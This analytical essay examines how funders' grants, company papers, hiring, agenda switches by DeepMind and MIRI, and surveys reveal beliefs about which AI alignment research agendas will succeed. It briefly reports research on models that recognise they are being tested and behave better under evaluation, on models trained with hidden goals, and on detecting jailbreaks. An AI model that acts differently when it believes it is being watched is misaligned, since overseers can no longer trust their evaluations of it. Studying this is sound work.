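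The definition of success is also unusually broad. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money will speed up progress towards higher-confidence alignment, or else help find evidence of why alignment is hard. Someone could expect all of Resolution's attempts at alignment to fail and still think it very likely to achieve one or the other.

In its launch announcement, Resolution described these attempts as a set of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and said that success in any one would increase confidence in a good outcome. If the funder thought the grant created a 16% chance that at least one would succeed, and the bets were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need about a 3.4% chance if there were five bets, or about 1.7% if there were ten.

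The funder may not have had a separate forecast for each bet. After it received the grant, Resolution was approaching 30 staff and still looking for a chief operating officer. According to its notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, the new officer would help decide how to divide money among its research bets. If Resolution had not yet settled how to spend the money, the grant total is very weak evidence about any particular agenda, including the work that came from Timaeus.

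The terms of the grant are more informative than its size. Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The funder seems to have been unsure whether such a new organisation could grow fast enough to use all the money. It could have made the second part depend on early research results, as in the pilot described earlier, but the published conditions don't mention research results. The funder may have thought useful results would take too long to appear, or it may have wanted the work to continue even if the first results were discouraging.

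The size of the Resolution grant is hard to compare with that of other grants. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The grant would have taken 95% of the 2024 amount but less than 16% of the amount expected for 2026, so Coefficient Giving could hardly have made it in 2024, even with the same opinion of Resolution. Redwood Research, which works on AI control among other topics, was to receive more than $70 million over two years. But neither announcement of the Resolution grant gives its duration, so we can't tell which organisation will receive more per year.

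The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation about it, whereas the review of MIRI had been long. This speed may not be a sign of confidence, because the funder had shortened its investigations generally. It thought advanced AI might arrive soon, and its staff were short of time. It approved $10 million for another new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

The earlier grants to Timaeus show how little a funder may say about an agenda as its support grows. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 for the group's operating expenses, which came as two grants. According to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, the explanation published with them in January 2025 was a single paragraph, which said that the work "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". That is compatible with almost any probability of this happening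 above zero. Together the grants were about three times as large as MIRI's first, but the public learned much less about what the funder believed.

In its review of 2024, Timaeus gave a possible reason for growing support. It had applied its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, which it said removed its main concerns about tractability. If funders agreed, they might have raised their estimate of what another dollar would achieve without changing their minds about whether singular learning theory was sound. The 2025 call for proposals mentioned the theory in an area with no star or dagger, so it gave no sign of special enthusiasm.

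Other funders have used the Resolution grant to judge their own decisions. In 2023, four people who make grants through Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to distribute, provided Timaeus's first $143,000. Manifund (2026) treats that money as if it had bought shares, and estimates from the size of the Resolution grant that the stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million that its whole programme of such grants had cost, so the calculation allows for grants that came to nothing. But the estimate is based on how much Coefficient Giving was willing to pay for the merged organisation, including people and plans that had nothing to do with Timaeus in 2023. Nobody yet knows whether the research will make AI safer, so the 53-fold return uses Coefficient Giving's implicit forecast as evidence that the Manifund grantmakers' forecast was right.

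## What do research agendas, hiring and changes of direction show?

Researchers also leave evidence about which work they expect to succeed when they write plans, publish papers, advertise or accept jobs, and switch agendas. The plans are probably the easiest to misread, because in most of them researchers explain why success would matter without claiming that it is likely.

### Theories of change

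A theory of change explains how a piece of work would bring about its intended result. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives one for pragmatic interpretability. According to this theory, researchers who apply interpretability skills to concrete problems can quickly develop tools for monitoring and controlling models, which would help with tasks such as detecting hidden goals.

A reader can tell a theory of change from a forecast by asking whether someone who expects the agenda to fail could still agree with the statement. To take two invented examples, such a sceptic could accept that "if we could read a model's goals, we could refuse to release a deceptive one", but not that "we will be able to read a model's goals by 2030". The first statement concerns V, the value of success, and only the second concerns p.

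Arb Research's reviewers also made only conditional judgments, guessing which alignment problems each agenda in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety would affect if it succeeded. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a post on how its work could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, for example by working out rigorously why a model had taken a harmful action. The team kept these theories separate from its argument about research methods because it thought readers could accept the methods and still disagree about where to apply them.

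The Shallow Review has other limits as evidence of belief besides the two hours spent on each entry. Its reviewers used only public information and did not collate funding figures, so readers can't compare an agenda's staff with its funding. They also say they mostly capture work that is easy to write papers about, and that their coverage of critiques is probably severely lacking. An entry with few critiques may describe work that nobody has bothered to criticise in public.

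Comparisons between years are no more reliable. The 2025 edition has about 800 links and the 2024 edition about 300, but the reviewers estimate that the field grew by around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360. They say they also searched harder, which seems to explain most of the increase, so the increase is weak evidence about anyone's confidence in alignment research.

### What companies publish

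Published papers at least show what researchers finished. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

| Topic | Papers |
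|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability: turning a model's internals into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness: preventing bad behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
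| Safety by design: building systems that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms: deliberately creating misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Commercial incentives, which Delaney and colleagues examined, could explain much of the pattern in the table, so the companies did not necessarily have great faith in human feedback and none in AI control. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend people, so a company would have reason to work on it even if nobody there expected it to make superhuman AI safe.

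Incentives also differ within a category. The category "enhancing human feedback" includes debate between AI systems, which Delaney and colleagues thought too undeveloped to help current products. Debate research brings the company that pays for it less in return now, so it is better evidence of what the company's staff believe about the long term than another paper on RLHF. But an observer can't attribute everything that incentives fail to explain to belief. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between topics, and they didn't assess how promising each topic was.

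The count also omits unpublished work, and companies have more reason to withhold some topics than others. Delaney and colleagues regard interpretability as relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could help attackers get past a model's defences. If companies published 90% of their interpretability papers and 30% of their robustness papers (invented rates), the 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers in the table would represent about 21 and 33 pieces of work, which would make robustness the larger programme.

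Even a complete count would treat a short paper and a year-long project as equal. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, calls this the biggest fault of his comparison of three companies and suggests weighting papers by something like their number of authors. That could matter a lot. Arb Research lists three items under pragmatic interpretability, with 8, 5 and 35 authors. The 35-author item is one-third of the list by paper count and 73% by author count, though neither figure measures the hours spent on it.

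In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team also questioned the data. After looking through the area he knew, he assumed that all of it was "fairly noisy". Delaney and colleagues had already corrected an earlier version that missed some papers because of bugs in their code. The count for model organisms was so small that two more papers would have tripled it.

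These counts are now out of date. Delaney and colleagues listed model organisms among three topics that they didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to pursue. The 35-author paper in Arb Research's list, whose authors include Anthropic researchers, is about a model trained to have a hidden goal. By 2025, Google DeepMind's team was also planning to study models of this kind, and cited improved techniques for making them as one reason. The rise of model organisms therefore seems to be at least partly due to the research becoming more tractable. Within about a year, it was clear that the single paper in the 2024 count did not reflect lasting disbelief.

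### Vacancies, jobs and headcounts

A job advertisement describes work that an employer wants done but doesn't yet have enough people to do. Google DeepMind's undated notice *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied* advertised for research scientists and engineers to join a new applied interpretability subteam. They would use a model's internals to make it safer in production.

The subteam was only just forming, so the notice shows what the employer planned. The employer wrote that interpretability methods needed further research before people could use them more widely. It presumably thought that more work could improve them, which is a belief about Δp. The ideal candidate had experience of both machine learning engineering and interpretability research on language models, a combination that may be hard to find. The employer said that it expected significant benefits for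 preventing catastrophe from AGI, but gave no odds. Safer products are also worth money to Google, so it would have had some reason to hire even without that expectation.

Counting vacancies can be misleading because posts that are hard to fill stay listed for longer. Suppose a control team and a theory team each lose three people a year and replace them all. If the control team takes six months to fill a post, it will have 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 vacancies open on average. If the theory team takes two months, it will have 0.5. The control team will seem to be hiring three times as fast, although both teams hire at the same rate and neither is growing.

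A researcher who accepts a job shows that she preferred the whole package to her other offers. At an AI company, the package includes advanced models, their training data and a great deal of computing power. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that it takes these advantages into account when it chooses projects. Someone may join for the access and then work on whatever agenda comes with it. A researcher who joined that team in 2024 to study one technique could also be working on something quite different in 2026. Anyone counting the researchers on each agenda would then mistake her decision to join for a choice of the new agenda.

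Headcounts often count the same person more than once. Arb Research's reviewers, for example, let people and papers appear under several agendas. If ten researchers split their time equally between interpretability and control, a list of names shows ten people on each agenda and twenty in total, but there are only five full-time equivalents (FTEs) on each and ten in total. An agenda with twelve people who each give it a quarter of their time has three FTEs, fewer than an agenda with five full-time researchers, who have probably risked more on it.

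Outsiders seldom know enough about how people spend their time to convert a list of names into FTEs. The names under pragmatic interpretability include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, and neither is likely to be working on it full time. The three listed items have 47 different authors. That falls within the reviewers' estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, but many of those authors presumably spent most of the year on other things, and other people may have worked on the agenda without being listed.

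### What a change of direction adds

If a researcher switches agendas after years on one, comparing her two choices removes some of the uncertainty in interpreting each. Her skills and tastes will be much the same on both dates. An observer who doesn't know how good she is at interpretability, or how much she enjoys it, can ignore both if neither has changed. Switching also takes time and effort, so she probably wouldn't do it over a small difference between the agendas.

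At least four explanations remain. She may think the old approach is less likely to work, or that too little time remains for it. A new opportunity may have appeared elsewhere, or other people may have joined the old agenda, leaving less for her to add. The earlier model, p = q(1 − e^(−kR)), can represent all four.

Suppose a researcher is equally productive on an old agenda and a new one, and values their success equally. The old agenda has a 40% chance of being sound (q) and 100 researchers (R), and the new one has a 15% chance and 20 researchers. Tractability (k) starts at 0.01 for both. The effect of one more researcher is given in percentage points.

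| What changes | p for the old agenda | Added to the old agenda | Added to the new agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she stays | 25% | 0.147 | 0.123 |
| Lower p: q for the old agenda falls to 20% | 13% | 0.074 | 0.123 |
| Less time: the old agenda is slow, and its k falls to 0.002 | 7% | 0.065 | 0.123 |
| New opportunity: q for the new agenda rises to 30% | 25% | 0.147 | 0.246 |
| New neighbours: the old agenda grows to 200 researchers | 35% | 0.054 | 0.123 |

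In each of the last four rows, she would do at least 1.6 times as much good on the new agenda, enough to justify switching even if the move sets her back considerably. Yet her estimate of the old agenda's chances falls in two of these rows, stays the same in one and rises in the other. The switch shows that her comparison of the agendas changed, but she may think the old agenda is more likely to succeed than she did before.

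An observer can't infer when a researcher changed her mind from the date she switched agendas. If the new agenda has to be 40% better to justify the move, she may have preferred it for years before the difference became large enough. A small piece of news could then prompt her to switch, and an observer would overestimate its influence.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

In 2024 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. The team hoped these tools might make any internal state of a model readable.

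In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the team, reported a test of whether the tools were useful in practice. They tried to detect prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful, including prompts with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, with new jailbreaks. They compared detectors built from the autoencoder's concepts with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity directly.

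The linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single concept couldn't fit its own training examples. One that used about 20 concepts fit them but did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks with simpler methods.

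Smith and colleagues wrote that their result alone didn't justify changing direction, but other researchers had reported similar failures in probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Suppose a valuable tool would fail any one test of this kind 60% of the time, and a less valuable one 90% of the time. Someone who began 50% confident that the tool was valuable would drop to 40% after one failure and to about 16% after four independent ones. These four were not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

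The team then gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems with whatever methods worked. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave reasons of all four kinds and qualified most of them.

| Explanation | The team's reason | The team's qualification |
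|---|---|---|
| Lower p | Progress on ambitious interpretability had been disappointing, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach | It might yet work with more time and investment |
| Less time | Research should pay off within about 10 years, and results within two to five years would be especially valuable | Fast feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away |
| New opportunities | Recent models show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when someone is testing them | Some important problems still have to wait for more capable models |
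| New neighbours | Less explored topics offer easier discoveries, and researchers had already put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders | It was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded |

Having less time seems the weakest of these explanations, since the team would have favoured a similar approach with 20 years left. The evidence for new opportunities is stronger. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They could hardly have done this work on earlier models, which rarely recognised tests. The method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

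Lower p also seems to be part of the explanation, but only for the ambitious goal. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". But Google DeepMind thought partial understanding could achieve a great deal, and said the strongest argument for changing was how effective the new approach seemed. It gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, which is a judgement about Δp. An observer who tracked only whether the team worked on "interpretability" might miss that it had changed its definition of success.

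The number of researchers would have suggested optimism about interpretability. By Wiblin's account, the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in the five years before Nanda gave his warning. These researchers had chosen interpretability at different times and for different reasons, so counting them couldn't reveal that one of the field's founders had lost hope in its original aim.

The assumption that the same people made both choices holds fairly well here. Six of the eight people who wrote the report on sparse autoencoders were also among the eight who wrote the December post. But switching probably took little effort, because the team thought its skills and tools transferred well to the new problems, so a modest change of belief would have been enough to justify it.

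The published reasons are also incomplete. The team wrote the post partly to persuade other researchers, and largely left out the advantages of working at Google that affect its own choice of projects. It said it had a lot of autonomy and denied trying to prove itself useful to the company. That may well be true, but the new approach also suits an employer that wants safer products, so the switch alone isn't enough to rule out some commercial influence.

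Outsiders commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about what the change revealed. One saw it as part of a wider trend in which everyone seemed to have given up on deeply understanding intelligence. Another replied that some people think modest, incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. The new agenda is consistent with both interpretations, since the team may have become more pessimistic about alignment, as the first comment suggests, or found a better way to help, as the second does.

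Others looked at much the same evidence and kept the ambitious goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between the pragmatic approach and the pursuit of a full, bottom-up understanding of networks. Leo Gao defended the latter in a post that December. Later results have supported the team's specific doubts. The team had complained that nobody knew how to interpret the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, which is how well it reconstructs a model's activity. In an artificial test with known answers, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts while explaining about 71% of the variation.

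One commenter thanked Nanda for writing the post because "Most people pivot quietly." If so, outsiders see an unusual sample of these changes. People are probably more likely to announce a change when they are confident in it and want others to follow, so researchers may change their minds less decisively than public announcements suggest.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI gave up more when it changed direction. After years of mathematical work on agent foundations, it put most of its effort from 2017 to 2020 into alignment projects that involved more engineering. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

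MIRI gave two reasons for the switch. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that governments might act, because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons. Someone who knew only about the switch couldn't tell how much each reason had contributed to it.

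The order of events helps to separate MIRI's loss of hope in its research from the new opportunity in policy as reasons for its change of direction. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI started to reduce its alignment research around then, and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. It turned to policy only in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the public conversation. The new opportunity therefore can't explain why MIRI cut back its research, but it may explain what MIRI did next. Dating the loss of hope to the 2024 announcement would place it about three years too late.

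It is harder to distinguish a lower probability of success (p) from a shorter time to dangerous AI, because MIRI judged research by whether it would succeed before anyone built such AI. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. MIRI no longer thought AGI was likely to be more than 30 years away.

Suppose a researcher gives alignment research a 30% chance of being on a sound path, and expects the field to close 2% of the remaining distance each year. If she expects to have 30 years left, she would put the field's chance of success at 0.3 × (1 − 0.98³⁰), or about 14%. Her estimate would fall to about 5% if she came to expect only nine years, or if she still expected 30 years but lowered the chance of a sound path to 11%. Only the second change would mean she had lost faith in the research itself.

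Both changes seem to have affected MIRI. It said GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, so they thought less time was left. It also thought most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the central difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away, and extra time alone wouldn't fix that.

A switch to policy can even reflect some faith in research. If an international agreement gave the field 60 years instead of nine, the chance of success in the example would rise from 5% to 21%. A policy campaign with a one-in-ten chance of getting that agreement would add about 1.6 percentage points, probably far more than one additional researcher could. MIRI wrote that it had become more pessimistic about alignment research having time to produce results if policy failed to provide more, so this reasoning may have played some part. Yudkowsky and Soares thought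 that people shouldn't even attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance their cognitive ability.

MIRI switched to policy efforts even though it called them very unlikely to save humanity. It chose them only because it considered all the other plans it knew of even less likely to do so.

The arrival of other groups in the field played a smaller part in MIRI's change of direction, as far as the public record shows. MIRI (2024) didn't say that alignment research had become too crowded, but it did see a gap in policy. Few scientists were candidly explaining the danger to policymakers or the public, and MIRI considered itself well placed to do so. One person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a note to the strategy update that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term lay more in research.

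Money doesn't explain the change well. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and didn't know whether the funders of its alignment research would support the new work. An organisation that wanted only to secure its income would probably have chosen something less risky. The switch is therefore better evidence of what MIRI believed than it would be if a funder had requested it.

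But the change was only partly a decision by the same people. Malo Bourgon became chief executive at about the time of the switch, and MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training new staff. A communications specialist who joined that year had not abandoned alignment research, so counting her would overstate how many people had changed their minds. In a reply to a post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that some alignment research continued there, "though much less than before".

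An observer could have learned little of this from MIRI's budget. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. Grants are just as easy to misread. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant to MIRI in 2025, MIRI had already put policy and communications ahead of research. An observer who knew MIRI for agent foundations could have read the recommendation as confidence in a mathematical theory rather than support for a halt to AI development.

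## Do inferred beliefs match what people say when asked?

The simplest way to check an implicit forecast is to ask the person what they believe. Three surveys have asked people who do, assess or fund alignment research about their beliefs. None asked for the probability that a particular agenda would succeed, but the answers still show some of the ways inference goes wrong.

### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

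In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

About 80% of these researchers were receiving money for their alignment work. The donation applied only to researchers with current funding, which probably raised that share. They generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. According to AE Studio, fewer than one in ten believed that today's methods would solve the core problem in time. An observer who inferred from their funded careers that they thought the field was doing well would have been wrong about most of them.

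A researcher can, without contradiction, expect the field to fail and think that her own work improves its chances. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so "fewer than one in ten" is not a forecast. All 125 might have disagreed that the field was "on track" even if each had given it a 40% chance of solving alignment in time.

Respondents also rated how promising they found broad kinds of research. They rated interpretability and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, highest. They put ways of improving current models, such as removing deception, second, plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves third, and theory, including provably safe designs, last. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers liked the first two because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. A researcher could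 find work promising in that sense without expecting it to solve alignment. AE Studio has a stake in this question because it pursues neglected approaches that would probably fall into the unpopular theory group.

After respondents gave their own views, they predicted what the alignment community as a whole would say. These predictions are the most useful part of the survey here.

| Topic | What they expected others to think | What they thought themselves |
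|---|---|---|
| Most promising research | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same |
| AGI within five years | Likely | Unlikely |
| Improving AI's capabilities and aligning it | Incompatible goals | Compatible goals |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Not very hopeful | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic |

Researchers predicted their colleagues' ranking of the agendas well but misjudged how hopeful those colleagues were and how soon they expected AGI. This is roughly what we would expect if they inferred beliefs from choices, because researchers can see which agendas their colleagues join but not how likely they think those agendas are to succeed. But researchers also read each other's papers and talk at conferences, so the result doesn't show that they relied on choices alone.

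AE Studio asked a separate sample of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, about causes instead of agendas. Respondents predicted that their community would consider AI risk and other threats to human survival the most promising causes, but they themselves rated global health and animal welfare higher. The predicted average rating for the survival threats was 4.43, and the actual average was 3.84. The predictions were closer to how the largest funders divided their money, and Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents may have mistaken the funders' priorities for the whole community's.

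A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* said this result was overstated. In the commenter's much larger surveys, AI risk came almost level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare, and the most engaged members favoured causes concerned with the long-term future. Even when people are asked directly, the results depend on who sees the forum post.

### What 53 experts said about 105 research areas

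O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, chose their respondents more deliberately. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of relevant papers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics. Each picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions:

- importance: would solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions to use, significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage)?
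- tractability: would another $10 million over two years bring significant, measurable advances?

The first question is close to asking for V and the second for Δp, so the survey separates two quantities that a grant combines. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the average ratings to give each area a "promise" score. The score can rank areas but not show how much more promising one is than another, since a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a rating of 2.

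The table gives the results for some of the 76 areas that received enough ratings, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
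| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 15 |
| Debate between AI systems | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 32 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 50 |
| Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 69 |

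Six of the top ten areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities, which agrees with AE Studio's result. Applying interpretability methods came 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which is central to reverse-engineering a network, came 60th. Respondents made this distinction nine months before Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability.

Company papers suggest very different priorities. In Delaney and colleagues' count, human feedback had the most papers and controlling untrusted AIs had none. Someone inferring beliefs from that count would have ranked control last, while O'Brien and colleagues' respondents ranked it 15th.

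Crowding could explain part of the difference. If companies already spend heavily on training models with feedback, another $10 million would change little, and the area should score low on tractability. But the importance question wasn't about extra money, and respondents also rated AI feedback (RLHF with ratings from a model instead of people) well below control on importance. Either these respondents valued the work less than the companies' researchers did, or the companies had commercial reasons for it. The categories in the two studies also match only loosely.

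O'Brien and colleagues describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities as underfunded relative to their importance. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised such work, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. Five responses are weak evidence about where money is short, especially since AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes already work on these evaluations.

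The averages come from very few people's ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to sixth place if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. Some averages also hide strong disagreement. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and the published average and variance would fit ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, in which case none of them would hold the "expert view" of 3.43.

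Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues call broad optimism. This can be compatible with AE Studio's "fewer than one in ten", because a person can think that $10 million would bring real advances in monitoring AI agents and also think that the field as a whole is not on track.

### What is one more researcher worth?

In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander came closer to asking people for their exchange rates. He asked readers with experience in alignment, especially in grantmaking, how much they valued various goods. He received 61 responses and kept 50, dropping the others mostly for failing a question that checked whether they understood the instructions.

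A dollar is worth different amounts to people with different budgets, so Alexander used one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS as his unit. Respondents also valued $1 million given to a good grantmaker in this unit, and the median answer worked out at $125,000 per researcher. He rounded this to $100,000 and warned that the estimates ranged widely.

Readers soon divided the medians by one another to see what respondents must believe. Improving US AI policy by "5 percentage points" was apparently worth the same as any of the following:

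- $8.1 million for a good grantmaker
- 13 technical AI academics
- 32.5 good video explainers
- 93 typical policy staff, or 4⅓ extraordinary ones.

One reader found this very implausible, since the US government has a $6 trillion budget and can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, and concluded that respondents were greatly overrating the alignment community. Another calculated that an extraordinary technical researcher was worth 1⅔ new organisations, and said that a couple of the implications sounded "super wrong". Alexander mostly agreed with the first reader, but pointed out that influential think tanks were asking for grants of only $2 million to $5 million. If a grantmaker with $8 million could buy that much improvement in policy, the exchange rate would be right.

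Some of the apparent absurdity came from the wording. One reader at first took "5%" to mean a small improvement in a government whose competence he thought was close to zero. Alexander meant that the centre of the range of possible policies would shift from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, judged by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome. Even with that definition, the reader would probably have taken the 32.5 explainers, because he didn't see much difference between the two percentiles. A respondent who imagined a huge difference would value the same shift far more, even if they agreed with him about what policy work can achieve.

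Dividing medians can also produce a belief that nobody holds. Here are three invented respondents who value both goods in units of one researcher.

| Respondent | Policy improvement | One video explainer | Explainers per policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Third | 400 | 2 | 200 |
| Median | 65 | 2 | 10 |

Dividing the first median by the second gives 65 / 2 = 32.5 explainers, but the three respondents' own rates are 6.5, 10 and 200. Criticism of the 32.5 figure would therefore not address any respondent's view.

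A commenter who seemed to work at MATS noted that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which would put that cost at $20,000 to $25,000. This would suggest that respondents considered MATS badly underfunded. Another reader, who thought MATS should probably get more money, objected to the inference because the survey had asked about a typical graduate, "at the center, not the margin", and the last person admitted is presumably worse than the typical one. Trainees have also spent dozens to hundreds of hours on reading and other programmes before they arrive, and that preparation had to be funded too.

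If a typical graduate is worth $100,000, an extra place pays for itself unless the extra graduate is worth less than a fifth to a quarter of that, so the first objection matters only if the drop in value is very large. The MATS commenter doubted that an extra graduate would be worth less than even 80% of a typical one, because mentors choose trainees by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people. The second objection could matter more. If earlier training cost others $50,000 per person (an invented figure), the full cost would be $70,000 to $75,000, and the return would fall from four or five times the cost to about 1.4 times. Whether to count that earlier training depends on what respondents understood by "creating" a researcher. The commenter wasn't sure whether it covered only recruitment and retraining or everything that had made the person a good candidate.

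### Odds from people who do the work

Researchers very rarely publish odds for their own agendas. *The Plan* is the clearest example in alignment research, giving itself a better than even chance of working in time. MIRI gave no number for its policy campaign, which it expected to fail but preferred to the alternatives. That preference is a good reason to work on a plan, since one with a 2% chance is the best available if the others have 1%. Both groups committed years to their plans, so an observer who knew only that could not tell which expected to succeed.

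More often, people state odds for the whole problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. In terms of the earlier model, he left because p was already high and he could add little to it. An observer who knew only that he had left might have guessed instead that he thought alignment was hopeless, or that another employer had offered more money.

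Transformer also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If preventing extinction were all that counted, further alignment research could now remove at most 5 to 8 percentage points of risk, down from perhaps 40 to 50. To be equally worthwhile, the same effort would then have to raise an agenda's chance of success by five to ten times as many percentage points. Dalrymple was still a programme director, so an observer could not have inferred from his job title that his estimate of V had fallen so far.

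His new figure isn't an estimate of how likely any agenda is to work, including those he funds. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents disagreed most about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", the area that covers his 2024 research on provably safe AI. Its average ratings were middling, at 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but the variance in each was above 2.6.

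### Are choices more honest than answers?

Asking people directly, as Manski recommends, works only if they answer carefully and candidly. Someone who doubts this could reasonably prefer to infer beliefs from choices, because choices commit more of people's time or money than survey answers do.

Carelessness is a problem in these surveys. AE Studio's survey took about 15 minutes. Nearly a fifth of the responses to Alexander's were unusable, and many respondents said they were very unsure or the questions were ambiguous. A reader who preferred the 32.5 video explainers admitted he hadn't thought about it much. Grantmakers who have to defend a decision to colleagues presumably think harder, though usually about one applicant rather than a whole agenda.

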